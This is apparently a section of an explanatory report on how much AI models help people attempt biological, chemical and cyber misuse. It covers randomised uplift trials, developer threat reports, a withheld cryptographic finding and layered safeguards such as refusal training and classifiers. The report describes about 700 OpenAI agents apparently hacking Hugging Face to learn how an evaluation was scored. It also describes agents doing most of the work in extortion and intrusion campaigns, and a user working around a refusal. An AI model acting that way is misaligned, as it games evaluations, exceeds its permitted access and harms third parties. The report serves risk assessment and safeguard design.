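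Assigning people to the groups at random helps because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined. This tends to even out such differences, so a gap between the groups that is too large to be chance is probably due to the AI.

In most trials so far, the AI gave advice and people did the work, much as they would with an AI confined to gathering information.

Two trials in 2024, using models that are now very old, found that access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to participants' scores. RAND, a US research institute, had 36 experts, students and novices plan a hypothetical biological attack, with or without one of two models. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50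 students, and avoided refusals by giving some of them a research version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher.

### Novices at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology tasks relevant to misuse. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most of them did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work either with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

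People in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. They could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research. People in the control condition used web search with AI summaries turned off.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and this one is well clear of 1, which would mean no effect. However, the figure appears to compare odds rather than plain accuracy:

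odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. It is also a gain of only about 12 percentage points, and novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong. The marking was harsh, since many questions required them to select every true statement and no false ones. Results varied a good deal between task sets:

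| Task set | Mean score, internet only | Mean score, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Programming task on DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the task in the last row, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because participants had to read the paper rather than search the literature for it. If so, much of the AI's value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

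#### Experts, and models alone

Four of the task sets had scores from human experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On virology troubleshooting, the experts scored 22.2 percent, about 5 points below the novices. On molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5 percent against the novices' 25.3 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the trial was designed to give novices ample time. The result therefore does not show that AI makes a novice equal to an expert, even on written tasks.

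The novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, nearly twice the novices' score with AI. A person can lower the score by asking a poor question or rejecting a correct answer. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

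Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8 percent on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Some participants had found the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on them early. The novices may therefore have contributed less than the 6.7-point difference.

The gap between the models and their users is a reason to expect uplift for misuse to grow even if the models do not improve, because people may learn to get more out of them. But deferring to a model helps only when the model is right, and a wrong answer that would lose a mark on a written test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

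#### The 89.6 percent figure

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is the share of participants whose written responses, as categorized by a language model, gave no indication of difficulty. It would therefore include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Many of the questions also looked like ordinary biology, which safeguards are supposed to let through.

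This percentage and several others in the same analysis match whole numbers out of 77, although only 57 people took part and some of them never had access to AI. The analysis probably counts people more than once if they worked on several task sets. The figure is fair evidence that 2025 safeguards seldom hindered biology questions at this level, but it doesn't measure how often they would stop openly dangerous requests.

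The main result has other limits. Only ten people answered the written task sets. Some participants had tested or prompted language models before, so they may have been better at using them than a typical novice. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which could have affected their effort. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one in virology on their own.

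### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

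Participants worked on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. In the other four, they had to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

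The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure in advance. The design was stronger on these points than the desk trial's.

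The main measure was whether a person completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, and those in the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7 versus 62.5 percent), but that comparison is less reliable because the people who stay in a trial may differ between the groups.

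The controls' success rate may be the more important number. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and specialists had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. Yet 55.3 percent of the novices in the control group managed it with ordinary web pages and videos. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

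#### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the three central tasks, four in the AI group and five in the control group. One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the control group would have reversed that result. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or having more than doubled it.

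The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The control group's actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It can still rule out a very large effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, which would be about 21 people. If each person really had a 27 percent chance, the probability of seeing so few successes would be

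P(4 or fewer of 77) ≈ 0.0000009

or about one in a million. A standard 95 percent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 1 to 13 percent. In the summer of 2025, then, AI did not enable most novices, or even a quarter of them, to complete this work in eight weeks. It might still have given a few of them a meaningfully better chance, and the trial was too small to tell.

#### Partial progress

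Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

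The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. In a model that accounted for this, the probability of a real benefit from AI was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

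Partial progress matters for misuse because someone working privately could keep going past the point when the trial ended. The trial counted participants as having failed even if they had reached the second-to-last step. It also barred them from studying or using AI outside the sessions, both of which a determined person would do. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials on the shelf and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. The 5.2 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could carry out a harmful project at home.

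### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people read the results as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. They thought the models had supplied the theory but the novices lacked the practical skill to apply it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

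They concentrated on a part of the DNA task done entirely at a desk, in which participants choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

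| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people who went to the bench with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with the 12 of 56 (21 percent) implied by the original count. About half of the 60 had effectively failed before the hands-on work began, partly because the models often recommended the wrong pieces.

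If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41 percent had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who found the right plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who chose the wrong plan might have failed in the lab anyway.

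They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. That expectation is reasonable, but it rests only on testing the newer models' answers, and nobody in the study used those answers in a laboratory.

### Anthropic's trials

Most developers have published few such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude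 Opus 4.

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for people with PhD-level training in biology. In a series of trials, they wrote a complete procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders awarded points and counted critical failures, each of which would be enough to ruin the whole procedure. There were 18 possible critical failures. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared three models:

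| Model | Score with AI | Control group's score, worked out from the uplift | Uplift as a ratio | Critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The people without AI also did better with the extra time, so each model's score needs to be compared with the control group from its own trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the Opus 4 control group's score would have given an uplift of about 2.4. With the right control group, it was 1.97. Anthropic had said beforehand that an uplift above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average, would be an important warning sign. Opus 4.5 was just below the first threshold, but with only 10 people using the model and 11 working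 without it, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little.

#### A moving threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The 12 biologists who used it averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for 10 people using Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than 6 people with only the internet. None of them wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The model averaged 4.0 in five runs without a person, so the biologists again added little or nothing to what it could do alone.

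An average of 4.3 would have passed the earlier mark of 4.5. By then, however, Anthropic was using a much more demanding one, fewer than 1.8. It had warned in the earlier system card that it might revise the threshold, which it considered very cautious. A simple calculation supports the change. If each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others, the chance that a procedure has none of them is

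- at an average of 4.5 failures: 0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent
- at an average of 1.8 failures: 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent

So at the old warning level, almost nobody would produce a flawless procedure. Anthropic also cautioned that even experts would find a perfect written procedure difficult to carry out. Still, a developer that relaxes a warning level shortly before a model crosses it invites suspicion, even when the new level is easier to defend.

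#### Trials since the summer of 2026

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a small chemistry trial. Seven PhD chemists worked on a planning task with the model, and three worked on it with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift but published no scores for the two groups, so outsiders cannot judge how large the uplift was. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, wrote plans with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

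That month's card also includes an earlier round of the crop-defence exercise that Anthropic repeated in September. Three teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, and two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this its strongest evidence that the model might replace scarce expertise. But if rankings were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and in September the specialists did slightly better. Together, the two rounds suggest that specialists and generalists perform similarly with the model's help.

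Neither round included teams without the model, so neither measured uplift. Graders in June estimated that what the teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This may well be right, but the forecasts for the laboratory trial show that experts' estimates can be far off.

### Why desk and laboratory results differ

AI made novices about 3.4 times as likely to answer correctly in the desk trial, and perhaps 1.42 times as likely to complete a task in the laboratory. The intervals for these estimates overlap slightly, so some of the gap could be chance, although probably not all of it. The desk trial's interval starts at an odds ratio of 2.63, which means novices with AI were about 2.4 times as likely to answer correctly, given the controls' 5 percent accuracy. The laboratory interval extends up to 2.62 times as likely.

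The age of the models cannot explain the gap, because both trials used the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. But it does limit what we can infer from either result about late 2026. If the models' errors caused much of the difficulty in the laboratory, a repeat with current models should find more uplift, particularly on tasks that depend on choosing the right materials. If the repeat found the same 5 percent success rate, the case for a lasting physical barrier would be much stronger.

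The trials also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored one answer at a time, while the main laboratory measure required three successes from the same person. This explains why the laboratory trial was so uncertain, but not why its effect was small. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9

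A longer sequence of tasks should therefore increase the ratio, if anything, but leave fewer successes from which to estimate it. If this explanation is right, a bigger or longer trial would find a clear effect even with the same models. The better progress through intermediate steps is some evidence for this explanation.

Physical skill is the most popular explanation and must be part of the truth, but it does not seem to be the full explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey technique better than text does, which would fit the popularity of YouTube. If physical skill were the only obstacle, better written advice would barely change laboratory results, whereas filmed demonstrations or practice would. AI should also have helped least where the work was most manual. But it helped most clearly with growing cells, a very hands-on task, and the problems in the DNA task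 were largely in the desk work.

Another possibility is that novices don't know what to ask. A model that could give the right answer may still be of little use to someone whose question leaves out a crucial detail. If so, better user training or a better interface would raise uplift without any change in the model, and people with some background would gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The results of OpenAI's 2024 trial tended in the same direction.

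In September 2026 Anthropic tried something similar with its science fellows, who are not weapons specialists. The fellows found they had to draw on their knowledge of the subject to ask questions that produced useful information, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

The laboratory data give this explanation less support than one might expect. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither prior experience with biology nor prior experience with AI made a clear difference to how much AI helped. But the team could check this for only one task, and nearly everyone in the trial was near the bottom of the experience scale. None of the trials has compared how well people with real training do laboratory work with and without AI, although they are the people most likely to turn good advice into results.

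A future trial could separate these explanations by adding a group that receives a correct written plan and no AI. If that group did far better than the people using AI, poor advice or poor questions would explain the difference. If it did no better, the obstacle would be the physical work. The plan group's success rate would also be a direct estimate of the highest rate those users could reach with any system that only gives written advice.

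Such trials are slow. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR argues that finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes running a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. METR also warns that trials may understate real capability, because participants take time to learn how to use AI well and other companies may build more helpful tools on top of the models.

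Even a clear result would not imply a proportional change in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

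## Recorded misuse and dangerous findings kept secret

Volunteers in a trial don't want to hurt anyone, so trials cannot show what people with bad intentions do with AI. Developers describe some real cases in threat reports, usually after closing the accounts involved, and police and prosecutors have documented a few others.

### Cases in which a person did the rest

In some recorded cases, an AI gave answers and left a person to act on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably operated from China, whose users asked for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings. They also had ChatGPT draft emails to state officials and policy analysts that resembled social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access. A research assistant could gather the information,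 and anyone with an email account could send the drafts.

In January 2025 Google's threat intelligence group reported that Iranian state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models partly to research defence organisations. Google thought that AI had made attackers more productive but had not yet given them new capabilities. That October OpenAI likewise saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).

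Both judgments predate the much stronger models of 2026. Novelty is also a demanding standard, because an old method can greatly help someone who could not use it before. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who had gotten remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities. Many of them seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. This is one of the few cases where a developer judged what users could have done without AI. However, Claude wrote much of the code as well as explaining it, so the case is not evidence about the effect of information alone.

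OpenAI's February 2026 report also describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. An organisation of that size can probably write its own plan or get one from another model, but a lone person might find a refusal much harder to get around.

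In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian influence campaign that used a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre hired local people to do research, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that they apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work rather than AI-generated text. Much like a research assistant, these employees gathered information in good faith, and someone else used it for a purpose they had not chosen.

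But much recorded misuse has little to do with research. In one scam OpenAI described, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. An operation's success also sometimes depended on things other than its content. Some AI-generated social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the content.

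### Cases in which an agent acted

Other cases differ because the AI carried out part of the harmful work. The August 2025 Anthropic report also described a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty targets and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

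The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for an attack. METR found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring an evaluation.

Confining the AI to information gathering would have blocked these attacks, or at least forced a person to carry out each step by hand. The attacks are evidence for restricting what agents can do, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a person can do with a report, although people often group both kinds of case together as AI misuse.

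A read-only system could have done only part of the AI's work in some operations. In one romance scam described in OpenAI's February report, an automated chatbot greeted victims and then handed them to human operators, who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. A read-only system could have drafted the messages but could not have run the chatbot.

### Violent attacks

On January 1, 2025, a US Army soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing the attack, and the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device like the one he used. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's responses had contained information already publicly available on the internet and warnings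 against harmful or illegal activities.

If OpenAI's statement is correct, ChatGPT revealed no secret, but it may still have made the attack easier. The attacker was a Special Forces soldier, so he may have needed little help. The police account shows that he asked ChatGPT questions, but not that he would have failed or given up without the answers.

A second case separates knowledge from materials more clearly. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. A federal complaint said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and accused another man of supplying him with materials. In the four-step chain, the program may have helped with a knowledge step, while the supplier allegedly helped with a physical one. The accused supplier died in custody soon after his arrest, so no trial tested these claims.

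There is no public record of a biological attack enabled by AI. This is good news, but such attacks are so rare that their absence tells us little about whether AI has changed the risk. Suppose that they normally occur once every ten years on average, and that AI has doubled the rate. The chance of seeing none in two years is then

- without the increase: e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, or 82 percent
- with the increase: e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent

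Two years without an attack are therefore only slightly less likely if the risk has doubled. The rate in this example is invented, but the difficulty applies to any rare event. The absence of attacks is stronger evidence against a very large increase, which fits the result of the laboratory trial.

### The rise in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to count. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's explanation suggests that the increase does not measure what attackers have learned from AI.

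The agency attributed the incidents to what it called agentic offensive frameworks. Security professionals designed this software to test their clients' defences, and attackers now combine it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One framework was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Such software searches exhaustively, learns from its failures and costs little to run. According to the NCSC, it exploited only known weaknesses, and its tools offered only what a typical attacker could already obtain.

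The frameworks supply knowledge and action together, so a count of their attacks cannot show how much harm the knowledge alone would have caused. The number of successful attacks on record also depends on several things that can change at once:

recorded successes = attempts × chance of success × share detected

If attackers make three times as many attempts and defenders detect twice the share of successful attacks, the number of recorded successful attacks rises sixfold, even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same. These numbers are invented, but the NCSC said that the frameworks let attackers work at greater scale. It also said that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so if attackers switch to them, defenders could notice a larger share of attacks.

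An attacker could also gain a lot from information without adding much to the count of incidents. A single report that leads a skilled group to the right target might produce one serious incident, while thousands of automated attempts against careless organisations produce many small ones.

The official picture can change quickly. At the start of November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that vendors were finding far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that went back to September. The two statements may concern different things, since attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that have been known for years.

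The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So even with automated attackers, the amount of harm depends largely on how well the target is secured.

### A mathematical result kept secret

In all of these cases a person or agent had already acted, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI treated a finding as dangerous before anyone had used it to do harm. The finding concerns cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove that a message or software is genuine. These methods depend on problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time.

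In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

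On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The next day, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

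#### How serious the threat is

All of them said that the public faced no immediate threat. Whitehouse did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery, and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. The companies said that the new US post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. In *Feds* (2026), Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA told operators in its accompanying guidance to remove several older methods, but did not describe any as broken.

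Outsiders cannot check much of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the discoveries weaken some mathematical assumptions or defeat the affected methods completely. Meanwhile, people online speculated that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Bostrom had warned that trying to suppress information can draw attention to it, and that happened here, although the companies kept the technical content out of public view.

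The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not only digital signatures, a leak could let adversaries read old messages they have collected, even after everyone has moved to the new standards. Nobody has said publicly which of the two the weaknesses affect.

#### Publishing some findings and withholding others

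Anthropic published some results of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. On November 30, Anthropic published theoretical work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Anthropic thought this work lowered long-term confidence in some lattice-based methods but had no practical consequences for today's security.

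All of these findings are mathematics that somebody could write in a paper. The companies' decisions seem to have depended on who relies on the affected algorithm and how practical an attack might be. This is what one would expect with an information hazard, which doesn't require the model to be able to take actions. OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, assumes that the model has suitable tools and access.

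The usual objection that information was already public also has no force against a new result. But secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may find them too. If five other groups each had a 20 percent chance of doing so within a year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent.

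This is a reason to use the time to replace the affected methods. The companies are doing so, and have brought forward the move of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

The episode supports the argument about confinement only in part. The companies have reported no misuse, and the models were unreleased systems undergoing tests of their cryptographic abilities, not products confined to searching and reporting. Nobody has published what tools the models used. If they needed to run long programs to find the weaknesses, they might not have found them as research assistants with a small sandbox. But once such a finding exists, a system can pass it on without any power to act.

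### Limits of case evidence

Real cases have an advantage over trials because the people involved meant harm, but the published cases are not a representative sample. A developer can detect misuse only on its own service, and most easily when users are careless. For example, some workers in the romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Biosecurity experts worried most about patient users who ask ordinary-looking questions over several months, and these users are much less likely to appear in a threat report.

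Attackers are harder to detect when they use several AI services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use more than one AI model. Each developer then sees only some of the requests, and each may look harmless on its own. If an attacker runs an open model on a private computer, no developer sees any of the requests. AI research assistants may be especially hard to monitor, because reading about a subject leaves few outward signs until somebody acts.

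Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's June 2025 report contained ten cases, selected as examples, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse. A developer may leave out a case to protect an investigation or to avoid teaching others a method. It may also prefer cases that it stopped early, because these make its monitoring look effective. More cases in a later report could therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more of them.

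Even when misuse is certain, its effects are uncertain. OpenAI estimated from the romance scammers' own messages that they might be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. It could not verify either figure, and criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

Court records have a different bias. Investigators usually search a suspect's chat history after an attack or an arrest, so they rarely learn about people who asked similar questions and gave up, or who found the answers useless. The fact that an attacker used a chatbot also becomes less informative as more people use them. If 60 percent of adults in a country use chatbots, about 60 percent of attackers there would probably have used one even if chatbots had never helped anyone commit a crime. The questions attackers asked are more informative, but someone who asks a chatbot about explosives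 today might have typed the same question into a search engine ten years ago.

A criminal case also has no control group, so it cannot measure uplift. Without the chatbot, the Las Vegas attacker might have found the same information through an ordinary search, or he might have given up, and chat logs cannot show which.

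## Safeguards on what an assistant may say

When a chatbot gives answers and a person acts on them, the developer can intervene only by restricting the answers or the account. An agent's actions need different controls. OpenAI, for example, needed separate safeguards for ChatGPT agent's information gathering and for its actions.

### Guarding actions and guarding answers

OpenAI tested how reliably ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails. The agent asked in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked every time before financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9 percent of the time before high-stakes messages. When the agent is logged in to a sensitive account, such as email or banking, the user also has to keep watching, and the agent pauses if the user goes idle or leaves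 the conversation.

These measures guard against the agent's mistakes and planted instructions, but a user who means harm will confirm the action. OpenAI relied mainly on training the agent to refuse harmful requests. The agent refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98 percent for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent built on o3.

Confirmations and supervised browsing play no part in OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI instead worked out which steps toward a biological weapon a model could help with, sorted biological content into three categories and set a rule for each:

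| Category | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse | Block |
| High-risk dual-use: meaningful practical help with engineering or growing self-replicating agents, including for vaccines | No detailed, actionable help | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual-use: general explanations and overviews | Answer | Answer |

The table would apply equally to a system that could only read and report. OpenAI's privacy rules also restrict the gathering itself. Under these rules, ChatGPT agent should not do online research to find or infer personal data that people reasonably expect to stay private. In tests, it refused 98.5 percent of privacy-invasive tasks.

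### From the training data to the user's account

A developer can control content at several points, starting before the model exists. It can remove documents on dangerous subjects from the training data so that the model never learns from them. This leaves less for later safeguards to catch but also makes the model less useful to honest specialists.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the finished model to decline some requests and answer others only in general terms. Deep research avoided unsafe answers 97 percent of the time on OpenAI's standard test and 89 percent on a harder version. On another test, which covered risky advice such as how to plan an attack, it scored 67 percent, about the same as o1 and well above GPT-4o's 40 percent. That test came from conversations in which hired testers had tried to draw out unsafe answers, so failures should be far less common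 in ordinary use.

Refusal training can also make a model too cautious. OpenAI checked for this with harmless prompts that mention dangerous things, such as a request to translate an alarming question into Spanish. Deep research handled 86 percent of them properly, compared with 79 percent for o1 and 71 percent for GPT-4o.

As a safeguard, OpenAI prevents ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities. But a blocklist works best for sites with no legitimate purpose. Much dual-use biology appears in ordinary scientific journals, and an assistant that could not open those would be of little use to biologists.

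Classifiers, separate models that sort requests or answers by topic or danger, check the main model's inputs and outputs. The developer can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users. OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers who know about biological threats, tries to stop banned users from returning, and may tell the police in extreme cases.

The last layer, trusted access, relaxes the others for some people by giving vetted users a less restricted version of the model.

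For deep research, OpenAI listed as safeguards refusal training, a blocklist, classifiers and filters on the output, and monitoring for abuse with enforcement. These all apply to what the system reads or writes or to who is using it, so OpenAI did not treat the system's inability to act as a sufficient safeguard. Five months later, it was still building a trusted access programme for ChatGPT agent.

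### A check in two stages

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for the checks around ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier first determines whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns it to one of the three categories, which determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI runs this check on all the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's use of external tools and the final answer. Checking tool use matters particularly for a research assistant because its searches and the web pages it reads pass through its tools.

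Such a check can be judged by its recall, which is the share of relevant items it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

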